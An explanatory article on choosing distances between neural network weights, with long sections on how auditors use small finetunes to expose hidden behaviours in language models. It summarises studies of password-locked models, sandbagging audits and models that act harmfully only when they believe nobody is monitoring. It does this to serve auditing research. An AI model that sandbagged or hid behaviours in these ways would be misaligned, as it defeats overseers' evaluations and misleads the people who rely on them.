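# Choosing a distance between neural network weights to measure how far finetuning has moved a model

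## Parameters, finetuning and what counts as a distance

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. Finetuning is further training that starts from a trained network and changes them again, often to give a general language model a narrower skill or a different manner. Researchers have many ways to measure how far finetuning has moved a model. They can compare the weights before and after, compare the two models' answers, or measure how much data and computing the change took.

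The choice of distance matters in AI safety because it affects whether a change to the weights counts as small. Some auditors, who test models for dangerous tendencies before release, argue that if a small change brings out a dangerous behaviour, the model already had that behaviour.

### Parameters and finetuning

A network with two parameters might take a number x, multiply it by w₁ and then by w₂, and return w₁w₂x. If w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, it returns 6x. Its parameter vector is then (2, 3), a point on a plane, and that plane is the network's parameter space. Large networks hold most of their parameters in matrices, which multiply long lists of numbers, with simple nonlinear steps between these multiplications. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, so its parameter space has 175 billion dimensions. One complete setting of its parameters is still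 a single point in that space.

Finetuning moves the point in a series of small steps. At each step, the training program runs the network on an example, measures the error, calculates how a slight increase in each parameter would change the error, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. Suppose a developer wants the small network to return 8 when x is 1, and defines the error as half the squared gap between answer and target. At (2, 3) the network returns 6. The error has a slope of −6 along w₁ and −4 along w₂, so a step with a learning rate of 0.05 (the factor that scales each shift) raises the two parameters by 0.3 and 0.2. The new point is (2.3, 3.2), where the network returns 7.36. The weight difference, which is the finetuned parameter vector minus the original one, is (0.3, 0.2).

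*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes full finetuning of a language model in the same form, as a move from Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ has as many entries as Φ₀. Even with that many entries, ΔΦ can have a small length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), which compares ways of merging finetuned copies of one model, the released parameter vector has a length of 1427.2, and one finetune moved it by 6.34, or 0.44% of that length.

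### LoRA

Fully finetuning GPT-3 for ten tasks produces ten files of about 350 gigabytes each. Hu and colleagues designed LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to avoid this. It freezes each original matrix W₀ and learns only an addition to it, the product BA of two thin matrices.

A matrix with 4096 rows and 4096 columns has 16,777,216 entries. A rank-16 LoRA adapter for it consists of a 4096 × 16 matrix B and a 16 × 4096 matrix A. Each has 65,536 entries, so together they have 131,072, or 0.78% as many as the original matrix. Their product BA is 4096 × 4096, and the finetuned matrix is W₀ + sBA, where W₀ is the original matrix and s is a scaling constant. B starts as all zeros, so training begins exactly at the original model.

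Rank limits the patterns the change can have. With rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so every row of their product is a multiple of A. If B is (1, 0, 2) and A is (0.1, 0.2, 0), the product has the rows (0.1, 0.2, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0.2, 0.4, 0). With rank 16, the change can be a sum of sixteen such matrices. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice for GPT-3 on the tasks they tried, although the full rank of its matrices is as high as 12,288. They did not expect such a low rank to work for every task. For a task in a language absent from the original training, they thought that retraining the whole model could certainly do better.

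There are therefore two ways to count how many parameters LoRA changed. Training adjusted only 131,072 numbers, but the product of B and A will ordinarily alter all 16.8 million entries of the matrix. The weight difference is the scaled product, since a developer can add it to W₀ and store the result as an ordinary matrix. LoRA also does not limit how far the weights can move, because large enough entries in B and A will move them as far as any full finetune.

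### Metrics, pseudo-metrics and divergences

In mathematics, a metric is a distance that obeys three rules. It is zero only between identical points, it is the same in both directions, and it is never longer than a detour through a third point (the triangle inequality). Straight-line (Euclidean) distance is a familiar example. From (2, 3) to (2.3, 3.2), it is √(0.3² + 0.2²), or about 0.36.

The triangle inequality bounds distances that nobody has measured. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, one finetune lies 6.34 from the released weights and 6.67 from a second finetune, so the second must be between 0.33 and 13.01 from the released weights.

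A pseudo-metric is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, like a metric, but it allows distinct points to be at distance zero. For the small network, the difference between the products w₁w₂ is a pseudo-metric. The distance between (2, 3) and (3, 2) is zero because both settings return 6x. In *Chapter 3* of his course notes on neural network training, Grosse (2021) describes the general version, which averages the difference between two networks' outputs over the data. He notes that it can be zero for distinct weight vectors and calls it a semimetric, another name for a pseudo-metric. This matters to an auditor because a distance of zero between two models means only that their outputs agreed on the data used.

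A divergence has to meet even fewer conditions. It is never negative and is zero between identical points, but it need not be symmetric or obey the triangle inequality. Squared straight-line distance violates the triangle inequality. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, it is 1 from 0 to 1 and 1 from 1 to 2, but 4 from 0 to 2. KL divergence is the expected log-ratio of the probabilities that two models give to outputs drawn from the first. It violates the triangle inequality too, and it is not symmetric. Between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, it is 0.51 with the fair coin first and 0.37 with the biased coin first.

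Published usage is less strict than these definitions. *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance* (Dhawan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses "distance" throughout and allows KL divergence as one choice. In machine learning, "metric" often means any score, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the length of a computer program. A reader who wants to add distances or reverse their direction has to check which of the rules the measure satisfies.

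### Weights, outputs and cost

A distance on the weights can be computed from the two parameter vectors alone, while a distance on the outputs requires running both models on a set of inputs and depends on those inputs. Dhawan and colleagues average the output distance over the training distribution. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026), a study of which LoRA parameters to train, compares the finetuned and original models' predictions for the next token (a word or a piece of one), using KL divergence and the overlap between the two models' 25 most likely tokens.

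A distance can also be defined by the resources needed to turn one model into the other. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, count the parameters that training has to change. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the bits in the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task using the model. Other candidates are the number of training examples and the amount of computation. Such a distance need not be symmetric, since destroying a skill can take far fewer resources than building it.

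Distance between weights and distance between outputs can rank the same changes in opposite orders. Moving the small network's weights from (2, 3) to (2.3, 3.2) is a straight-line distance of 0.36 and changes its output at x = 1 by 1.36. Moving them from (2, 3) to (3, 2) is a distance of 1.41, about four times as far, but doesn't change the output for any x.

Something similar happens in language models. *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, compares two finetunes of one base model. One changed the weights by 0.602% and the other by 0.506%, relative to the size of the original weights. The paper also measures how far each finetune shifted the hidden states, the intermediate numbers a network computes on its way to an answer, on the same prompts. The finetune that changed the weights more shifted the hidden states less, by 27.8% against 87.1%. Which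 finetune changed the model more therefore depends on the measure. The comparison does not settle which one changed the model's answers more, because hidden states are not outputs.

### Describing a change and inferring from it

Researchers use these distances in two ways. The simpler is to report how much two models differ, and where. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) does this for a network trained on orbital trajectories. For each layer, it divides the length of the weight difference by the length of the original weights. The ratio stays below 0.02 in the network's early blocks and exceeds 0.10 in the deep ones. The paper takes this as support for the idea that finetuning had overwritten the network's model of physics, but the ratios show only how much each layer changed, and other evidence is needed to establish what the deep blocks did before finetuning.

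Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that modifies another firm's general-purpose model may take on a provider's legal duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, this happens only when the modification uses more than one-third of the computing used to train the original. The guidelines therefore measure distance by the computing used. They are not legally binding, and the Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the Act.

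The other use is inference, where the size of the change serves as evidence about the original model. Visible behaviour may not be enough evidence, because a latent capability "may be indistinguishable from an absent one" when one compares only what models demonstrate (*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, 2026). Vergara-Browne and colleagues study the hypothesis that language models learn most of what they know in their first, general phase of training. They treat a short program for adapting the model as a sign that the model already contained the information. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to hidden behaviours, which a model shows only in contexts the auditor has not found.

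A description only has to measure the change that someone actually made, but an inference depends on the smallest change that would have been enough. A finetuning run finds only one route, perhaps a roundabout one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that no procedure can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so every program they find gives an upper limit. An inference also requires a comparison, to show that the distance is small relative to what other models would need. Kane and colleagues run the same finetuning on control models, which are of similar size and which they believe lack the behaviour, or on control behaviours that they have no reason to think the model hides.

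### Four requirements for a useful distance

A distance meant to track behaviour should ignore changes to the weights that leave the function untouched. If two parameter vectors give the same output for every possible input, no one could tell the models apart by using them. Grosse calls a measure natural when it depends on the distributions themselves, not on how they are parameterized. This requirement conflicts with the definition of a metric. A metric on the weights must give (2, 3) and (3, 2) a positive distance because they are different points, but under this requirement the distance should be zero because both give the same function. Any distance that fully meets the requirement for such a network is at best a pseudo-metric on the weights.

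The distance should also respond to the changes in behaviour that matter, which are harder to define because they depend on the purpose. Suppose one finetune switches a model from American to British spelling in every reply, and another makes it give dangerous advice on one prompt in ten thousand. A measure that counts the share of replies that differ gives the first a value of 1 and the second a value of 0.0001. That ordering might suit a publisher, but an auditor would want the reverse. The rare case is realistic, since Kane and colleagues trained test models that fail to warn users of clear dangers only when the instructions say that nobody reviews the replies.

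A practical distance must be computable for models with billions of parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model fill 16 gigabytes, and a program can subtract one such file from another in a single pass. A distance that takes every pair of parameters into account would need a table with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which is too large to store, so it has to be approximated. Dhawan and colleagues note that computing a distance between outputs directly requires having the training data and running both networks on it, and they developed their approximations to avoid this. Measuring distance by how much finetuning is needed to get from one model to another may require many finetuning runs.

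The last requirement is that values be comparable across models. Models with different architectures do not share a parameter space, so an auditor can only compare how far each one moved within its own space, and those two distances may not be on the same scale. Suppose finetuning shifts every parameter by 0.001. The straight-line length of the change is then about 89 in a model with 8 billion parameters and about 179 in a model with 32 billion, though each parameter moved equally far in both. An auditor can correct for this by dividing by the length of the original weights or by measuring against a control model. Describing successive versions of a single model often requires neither correction. The inference from a small change needs at least one of them, because it can involve comparing different models. Kane and colleagues, for instance, compare a 27-billion-parameter model from Google's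 Gemma family with 32-billion-parameter models from two other developers.

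## The argument that a small change exposes a hidden behaviour

Auditors usually test a language model by sending it prompts and reading the replies, so they can miss a hidden behaviour. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) call a capability hidden from an auditor when some reasonable prompt brings it out but the auditor does not know which one. They point out that it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, because the right prompt may be hard to find.

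An auditor can easily check a suspect prompt by running the model on it, but finding one is much harder. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible twenty-token prompts. Kane and colleagues cite a large automated search that found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, falsely report having run code. The same search found no prompt that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Such prompts may not exist, or the search may have missed them. Even when a search succeeds, the existence of a bad prompt does not distinguish one model from another, because someone with enough control over the input can get almost any model to produce almost any text. The auditor needs contexts that the model could plausibly encounter in use.

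Finetuning avoids this search. The auditor changes the weights until the behaviour appears on ordinary prompts. If a small change is enough, the auditor concludes that the model already had the behaviour.

### Four premises

That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. A model with a hidden behaviour has a nearby parameter setting that shows it openly.
2. A model without the behaviour has no such setting nearby.
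3. Finetuning finds the nearby setting if there is one.
4. Distances mean the same thing across models and behaviours.

To make "nearby" exact, let B(θ) be a score for how openly the parameter vector θ shows the behaviour on the auditor's test prompts, and let τ be the score that counts as open. For an original model θ₀, the distance to the behaviour is

D(θ₀) = min { d(θ₀, θ) : B(θ) ≥ τ },

where d is whichever distance the auditor has chosen. It is the length of the shortest move that ends at open behaviour. A finetuning run that ends at some θ₁ with B(θ₁) ≥ τ shows only that D(θ₀) is at most d(θ₀, θ₁). *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* describes its own counts in the same way, as "upper bounds on the minimal number of parameters".

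An upper bound on the distance to open behaviour is more useful for showing that a model has a hidden behaviour than for showing that it doesn't. If finetuning produces the behaviour openly after a small change, the distance must be small, but this is evidence of a hidden behaviour only if models without it are farther away. If finetuning makes a large change or fails, the distance may still be small, because finetuning may have missed a closer set of weights that shows the behaviour. To conclude that the model has no hidden behaviour, the auditor has to assume both that a small change would expose one and that finetuning would find that change.

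### A model with three parameters

A very small model illustrates the definition. Its harmfulness is h(t) = v·relu(w·t − b), where relu returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The trigger t is 1 in the context that sets off the behaviour and 0 everywhere else. Both versions of the model have w = 1 and b = 0.5. The hiding model has v = 1, so its harm is 0.5 with the trigger and 0 without it. The control model has v = 0 and is harmless in both cases, so an auditor who tests only at t = 0 sees no difference between the two.

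Suppose open behaviour means a harm of 0.5 without the trigger (t = 0). The parameter w then drops out, leaving h(0) = v·relu(−b), so b must be negative and v·(−b) must equal 0.5. The hiding model starts at (v, b) = (1, 0.5). Moving b alone to −0.5 would make the behaviour open at a distance of 1, but the shortest move ends near (1.27, −0.39), at a distance of √(0.27² + 0.89²) ≈ 0.93. The control starts at (0, 0.5) and has to raise v as well. Its nearest open setting is about (0.82, −0.61), at a distance of 1.38.

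A threshold anywhere between 0.93 and 1.38 separates the two models, while both would fail at a threshold of 1.5. The auditor cannot work out where to set the threshold from the figure 0.93 alone. The distances also depend on how much harm counts as open behaviour. If a harm of 0.01 is enough, they become 0.51 and 0.58, because most of the move in both models consists of bringing b down to zero.

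The same model shows how finetuning can miss a near setting. At t = 0 and b = 0.5, relu receives −0.5 and returns zero, and it still returns zero after a slight change to v or b, so the error has no slope in any direction. Finetuning on examples without the trigger would therefore leave both models unchanged, although the hiding model has an open setting 0.93 away. Large networks have many such units and rarely get stuck so completely, but the existence of a near setting still doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

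### Tests on models built to hide a capability

Greenblatt and colleagues made models whose hidden capabilities they could verify. They finetuned each one to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. For programming problems, the strong model was a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek and the weak one was Pythia-1B. They then finetuned these password-locked models without the password and measured how much of their original performance they recovered.

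On tasks with long answers, such as code and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorise. Training on one group of problems usually recovered performance on the others too, even when each group had its own password.

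These results support the idea that finetuning can easily expose a hidden capability, but they also show that success depends on the quality of the demonstrations or of the model's own attempts. Finetuning on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama-7B, often left performance far below the level reached with the password, regardless of the number of demonstrations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct answers and needs no demonstrations, recovered most of the performance on code. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model's attempts were so poor that training had little to reward.

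The locking in these experiments was done by finetuning, which might make it unusually easy to undo. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models of 18 million parameters in the locked state from the start, on an artificial task. Unlocking them still worked, but it took two to four times as much data.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of bringing out a hidden capability, using password-locked models and a new kind of test model whose capability is harder to bring out. On multiple-choice questions, prompting worked on both kinds of model, while steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a network's internal activity, failed on both. On a programming task, only finetuning brought out the new models' capability. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend finetuning whenever evaluators can do it.

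A more direct test compares models that behave alike but have different histories. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until their outputs almost matched. They gave a randomly initialised network the same training, then finetuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the other two. The result was the same in an experiment that used multiplication and division in place of Korean.

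An auditor could find almost nothing in these models' outputs to show which one had once known Korean, but finetuning still revealed it. The result supports the claims that a suppressed ability stays near and that an absent one is farther away. However, the models were small, and a whole language is a much larger ability than the behaviours auditors look for.

Some hidden behaviours nonetheless resist finetuning, so a failed attempt to bring one out does not clear a model.

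### Models without the behaviour may also be close

The premise that a model without the behaviour needs a large change to acquire it is harder to defend. Greenblatt and colleagues cite several groups who undid a model's safety training by finetuning on very few examples, and add that it is unclear whether such finetuning exposes a hidden behaviour or restores one that had been removed. If the auditor's threshold is loose enough to include changes of that size, every safety-trained model is close to a dangerous one, and the auditor learns nothing about a particular model from the test.

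Some behaviours are also easy to learn. According to *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, a developer could probably train even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to misbehave whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. If a short finetune produces this behaviour, that is only weak evidence that the model already had it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and outside partners. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they concealed abilities during tests. A second team had to find those two. Using prompts and measurements of the models' internal activity, it classified one of the five models correctly. In the next phase, the second team could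 also finetune. It trained models on a single correct demonstration of the task under test, and its score rose to two out of five.

In the game and in later analysis, training on one demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbagging models on the tasks where they had held back. But it also raised an honest model's score on graduate-level science questions by 10 percentage points, and the second team continued to suspect that model. An ordinary reference model also gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. The team missed one of the sandbagging models because it had no time to train on the one task where that model underperformed, and training on other tasks did not reveal the gap.

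### Elicitation and teaching

The honest model's 10 points may have come from elicitation, where finetuning brings out an ability that ordinary prompts did not fully use, or from teaching, where it adds something the model lacked. The argument from small changes depends on the assumption that elicitation takes only a small change to the weights and teaching takes a large one.

The claim that teaching a model a behaviour takes more finetuning than eliciting a hidden one holds best when the model lacks the necessary knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on data from which text about dangerous biology had been removed. These models resisted finetuning on such text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. By contrast, the paper notes that others have consistently needed only several hundred steps or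 fewer to undo existing safeguards added after training. The gap between elicitation and teaching may be much narrower for a change of manner, because even a model that has always been polite needs few new facts to become rude.

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) propose a distinction based on the set of behaviours that a model can produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. Finetuning elicits a capability if it makes behaviours already in that set more likely, and creates one if it adds behaviours to the set. The budgets are needed because language models give some probability to a vast range of token sequences, so the set of all outputs with nonzero probability would be too broad to use.

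Their equation for reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its original form shows how gradual this boundary is. If p₀ gives the original probabilities, q the probabilities after training, R the reward and β the strength of the pull back to the original, then for two replies a and b

log [q(a)/q(b)] = log [p₀(a)/p₀(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)]/β.

Suppose reply a is harmful and reply b is the only alternative. If the original model gives reply a once in a thousand tries, the first term on the right is about −6.9, and a reward advantage of 6.9β makes the two replies equally likely. If it gives reply a once in a trillion tries, the advantage has to be 27.6β. The reply is a billion times rarer in the second case but needs only four times the reward advantage. In practice the difference is larger, because training on a model's own samples cannot reward a reply that never turns up. But the equation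 provides no natural cutoff for elicitation, and Li and Liu accept that what is reachable depends on the computing budget and on how one samples and scores the replies, so an auditor who relies on their definition still has to choose a threshold.

Other researchers try to distinguish elicitation from teaching by how much information training supplies. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* associates elicitation with few bits and teaching with many, and *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example can elicit much of a capability that a model already has.

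### Ability and tendency

Most of this evidence concerns abilities, such as writing correct code or understanding Korean, but many of the behaviours that worry auditors are tendencies. A capable language model can write a threatening letter for a novel without tending to threaten people. Similarly, Kane and colleagues told Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to write emotionally distressed replies for their finetuning data. Haiku wrote them, but that does not show that it is prone to distress.

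The distinction weakens any test that pushes a model into a role. Kane and colleagues tried ten such attacks on five test models, each with its own hidden behaviour, and on five controls without one. Some attacks supplied the opening words of a bad reply for the model to continue, and others asked it to speak as a different character. The test models and the controls produced the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates, presumably because both were capable of it and the attacks elicited it.

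Finetuning also moves the model towards the behaviour. When the behaviour is a tendency, the control model is usually capable of it too, so a small change in weights may be enough to make the control show it openly. The auditor then has to detect a difference in how readily the two models adopt a behaviour that both are capable of.

In *Poser*, Clymer, Juang and Field (2024) finetuned 36 copies of LLaMA-13B to choose between two actions in role-play scenarios. Eighteen copies always chose the benign action. The other eighteen chose a harmful one when the scenario implied that they would get away with it, for example because nobody monitored access to data. Matching each benign model with each deceptive one gave 324 pairs. The task was to identify the deceptive model in each pair, using only prompts on which both models chose the same action.

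One strategy was to finetune both models to choose harmful actions and flag whichever had learned more by the fourth training step. This identified the right model in 90% of pairs with a LoRA adapter on a single layer and in 63% with full finetuning. Guessing would identify it in 50%. Comparing how confident the two models were in their answers, without any finetuning, identified it in 64%.

The 90% is probably optimistic, because Clymer and colleagues picked the fourth step after looking at the true answers. They also acknowledge that pairing the models makes detection artificially easy. An auditor in their test knows that exactly one of two models is deceptive, while a real auditor has one model and doesn't know whether it is deceptive. The deceptive models had also already practised choosing harmful actions, in the scenarios where they expected to get away with it, and the benign models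 had not. Their faster learning could reflect that practice as much as any disposition.

### Why the argument needs controls

The experiments give several reasons to doubt that an auditor could publish one distance threshold and apply it to every model, because the same distance may mean different things in different cases. Greenblatt and colleagues needed one demonstration to unlock a programming ability and a few hundred to unlock multiple-choice performance, although both were equally hidden. When Kane and colleagues finetuned a limited number of parameters, the habit of leaving a task half finished was hard to train into all five test models, including the one in which it was already hidden.

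A model's distance from a behaviour also depends on its training history. *DETER* (2026) reports that suppressing a subject during a model's original training more than doubled its resistance to later finetuning on that subject, compared with filtering the data alone or suppressing the knowledge afterwards. Two models that do equally badly on a test of that subject can therefore be at quite different distances from doing well. In the toy model, multiplying w and b by ten and dividing v by ten also changes the distances, without changing h.

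The size of the improvement, like the size of the change, is an unreliable measure of what a model was hiding. One of the sandbagging models in the auditing game scored 13 points higher on a set of hacking challenges when it received its password, but about 35 points higher after training on one demonstration. An auditor who relied on the second figure would have considerably overestimated the hidden ability.

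Controls are the usual remedy. An ideal control is identical to the suspect model except that it lacks the hidden behaviour, as in the toy model when v is set to zero. Researchers can build such a control in the laboratory, but none exists for a commercial model. The substitutes, other developers' models or other behaviours, introduce differences of their own. Finetuning also gives only an upper bound on the distance for the control, as it does for the suspect. If finetuning moves the suspect by 1.0 and the control by 1.4, the control's true distance could still be smaller. The comparison assumes that the same training procedure overshoots the true distance by a similar amount in both models.

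Kane and colleagues have not established how often their method flags models that do not hide a behaviour or misses models that do. Those rates matter a great deal when hidden behaviours are rare. Suppose that one model in a hundred hides a given behaviour and that a test is right nine times in ten, both for models that hide it and for models that do not. Among 1,000 models, the test would flag 9 of the 10 that hide the behaviour and 99 of the 990 that do not. Only about 8% of the flagged models would be hiding it.

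### Elicitation as a bound on risk

A developer deciding whether to release a model may need to know only the worst it could do, and not whether it was hiding anything. Redwood Research describes a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper limit on how badly a model will score on some measure of risk once it is in use. The developer finetunes the model to do as well as possible at a dangerous task and treats the result as that limit.

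This use does not need the most doubtful premise, that a model lacking the ability must move far to gain it. If the finetune teaches a little as well as eliciting, the estimate only becomes more cautious. Taylor and colleagues similarly say that detection has to avoid false accusations, while elicitation only has to ensure that no model underperforms. However, a finetune that teaches a great deal would make every model look dangerous.

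The argument for trusting such a limit is that deliberate underperformance should be easy to train away. A model that underperforms on purpose has to reason that it should do badly on the test. Training will probably remove that reasoning if doing so reduces the error, and the rule "do not hold back" is simple enough to learn from a few examples. Redwood Research adds that evaluation and deployment may differ by only a few cues, which a small change to the weights could override. The results from password-locked models fit this account.

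The argument can fail even if the model does not resist its training. Demonstrations show a model how a person would do a task, but the model may have better methods. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, AI agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do, so training them to work like the experts could make them worse. Human demonstrators also cannot show skills they lack. Greenblatt and colleagues found a similar limit when weak demonstrations failed to elicit strong performance. They concluded that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

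Finetuning the weights can also fail to reveal what a model could do with outside information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, which lacked dangerous knowledge, could still use it when it appeared in the prompt. A search tool could put it there, so an evaluation without one would underestimate what the model could do with that tool.

Researchers testing elicitation can confirm that finetuning recovers a hidden capability only if they have another way to reveal it, such as a password. These tests would therefore miss any ability that no known method can reveal. Taylor and colleagues add that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for their own reasons.

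For now, they recommend that developers train models directly on the tasks under evaluation to remove any sandbagging, without first trying to prove it exists. That may give a better estimate of what a model can do, but it doesn't show whether the model was concealing anything, which the argument from small changes was meant to determine.

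## Norms of the weight difference

An auditor who wants to know how far a model is from a behaviour must choose a distance. The simplest distances are norms, which express the size of the weight difference as a single number. A change that is small under one norm can be large under another, and a change with a small norm can still have a large effect on behaviour.

### Four norms

Suppose finetuning adds a matrix ΔW to one of a network's weight matrices, W. The Frobenius norm of ΔW is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Computed over all of a model's parameters, it is the Euclidean distance between the original and finetuned weights. This norm doesn't distinguish a large change to one parameter from small changes to many. For example, moving one parameter by 1 gives the same norm as moving a million parameters by 0.001 each.

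The largest-entry norm is the size of the biggest change to any single parameter. For those two changes, it is 1 and 0.001. Moving a billion parameters by 0.001 each would still give 0.001, because the norm doesn't depend on how many parameters move.

The spectral norm of ΔW measures how much finetuning can change a layer's output. The layer multiplies its input x by W, so finetuning changes the output by ΔWx. The spectral norm is the greatest length ΔWx can have when x has length 1. If it is small, the output changes little for every input of that length.

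The relative norm is the norm of the change divided by the norm of the original weights, usually with the Frobenius norm for both. The result depends on whether it is computed for the whole model or for each layer. Suppose a model has two layers, one with a norm of 100 and the other with a norm of 1. A change of norm 1 to either layer is a change of about 1% to the whole model, but it is 1% of the large layer and 100% of the small one.

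The Frobenius, largest-entry and spectral norms each define a metric on weight matrices. The relative norm does not, because it divides by the norm of the starting weights, so the distance depends on which model is the starting point. Doubling every weight is a 100% change, while halving them again is a 50% change.

Norms can disagree about which of two changes is larger, even for a 2 × 2 matrix. Suppose one finetune adds 0.3 and 0.4 to the diagonal entries, and another adds 0.25 to all four entries. Both changes have a Frobenius norm of 0.5. The diagonal change is larger by the largest-entry norm (0.4 against 0.25) but smaller by the spectral norm (0.4 against 0.5).

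In larger matrices the gap can be much wider. Here are three changes to a 1000 × 1000 matrix, all with a Frobenius norm of 1:

| Change | Frobenius norm | Largest entry | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in every entry | 1 | about 0.005 | about 0.06 |
| Rank-one change, spread evenly over all entries | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Change to a single entry | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The spectral norm of an n × n matrix of independent noise is about 2√n times the typical size of its entries. The noise here has entries of typical size 0.001, so its spectral norm is about 0.063. The evenly spread rank-one change has entries of the same typical size, but their effects add up for one input direction, so its spectral norm is about sixteen times that of the noise.

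For an input in a random direction, however, all three changes have the same average effect. The root-mean-square length of ΔWx is the Frobenius norm divided by √1000, or 0.032. The Frobenius norm measures the average effect over all input directions, while the spectral norm measures the worst case. The worst case is twice the average for noise and 32 times the average for a rank-one change.

Whether the average or the worst case matters more depends on the inputs the layer receives. Large, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, argue that the weight changes made by training have close to the worst-case effect. Each gradient update is a sum of products between error signals and the layer's inputs, so it lines up with those inputs. They find that the spectral norm of such an update, rescaled for the layer's dimensions, gives a fairly tight estimate of how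 much the layer's output will change on the inputs that produced the update.

Low rank limits how much the spectral and Frobenius norms of a weight change can differ. For a change of rank r, the spectral norm is at least the Frobenius norm divided by √r, so for a rank-16 LoRA adapter it is at least a quarter of the Frobenius norm.

### Why changes in many layers compound

A network feeds the output of each layer into the next, so a change in an early layer passes through all the later ones. Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, derived a distance that takes this into account. They start with a network that multiplies its input by two numbers, like the earlier example with weights (2, 3). If the two weights change by fractions r₁ and r₂ of their size, the output changes by a fraction of at most

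(1 + r₁)(1 + r₂) − 1.

Moving the weights from (2, 3) to (2.3, 3.2) changes them by 15% and 6.7%, so the limit is 22.7%. The output at x = 1 reaches this limit, rising from 6 to 7.36. But changes can cancel out. Moving from (2, 3) to (3, 2) changes the weights by 50% and 33%, for a limit of 100%, although the output stays the same.

For a network with L matrices, the distance becomes

(1 + ‖ΔW₁‖/‖W₁‖) × … × (1 + ‖ΔW_L‖/‖W_L‖) − 1,

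where the bars stand for Frobenius norms. A 1% change in each of 32 matrices gives 1.01³² − 1, or about 0.37. A 10% change in each gives about 20, so making the change ten times as large makes the distance more than fifty times as large.

This formula can also distinguish changes of equal Euclidean length. If the 32 matrices have the same Euclidean length, changing each by 1% moves the weights the same Euclidean distance as changing just one by 5.7%. The layer-product distance is 0.37 when the change is spread over all the matrices and 0.057 when confined to one.

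The layer-product distance is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. A 2% change in each of 32 matrices gives a distance of 0.88, while two successive 1% changes in the same direction give about 0.37 each, or 0.75 in total.

Bernstein and colleagues prove a limit on how much a deep network's output can change, which is the product multiplied by (κ²β/α)^L rather than the product alone. Their theorem assumes that each nonlinear step scales the length of any input, and of any difference between two inputs, by a factor between α and β. It also assumes that no matrix, whether original, finetuned or the difference between them, stretches one direction more than κ times as much as another.

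The extra factor disappears only if α equals β and κ is 1, meaning that every matrix stretches all directions equally. With κ = 2 and 32 layers, the factor is at least 4³², or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which makes the limit useless. Bernstein and colleagues therefore present the product without this factor as a modelling assumption.

Common networks break these conditions. The relu function turns every negative input into zero, so no positive α works for it. Bernstein and colleagues treat it as if it passed on half of its input. A LoRA adapter breaks the condition on κ because a low-rank change has no effect in most input directions.

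Full finetuning may come closer to meeting that condition. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, examined the weight changes in four models after reinforcement learning. The average rank of the changes was more than 99% of the maximum. A full-rank change has some effect in every direction, but the effects may still be very unequal.

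Bernstein and colleagues also tested the idea on networks of 2 and 16 layers trained to classify handwritten digits. They froze each network at ten points during training and moved every matrix along its gradient by the same relative amount. In the 16-layer network, the error and its gradient changed roughly exponentially with the size of the move. The effect was much milder in the 2-layer network.

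Both networks were plain stacks of layers, whereas language models have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that skip connections reduce a network's effective depth. If so, the figure of 0.37 for 32 matrices may overstate the compounding in a language model.

### The modular norm

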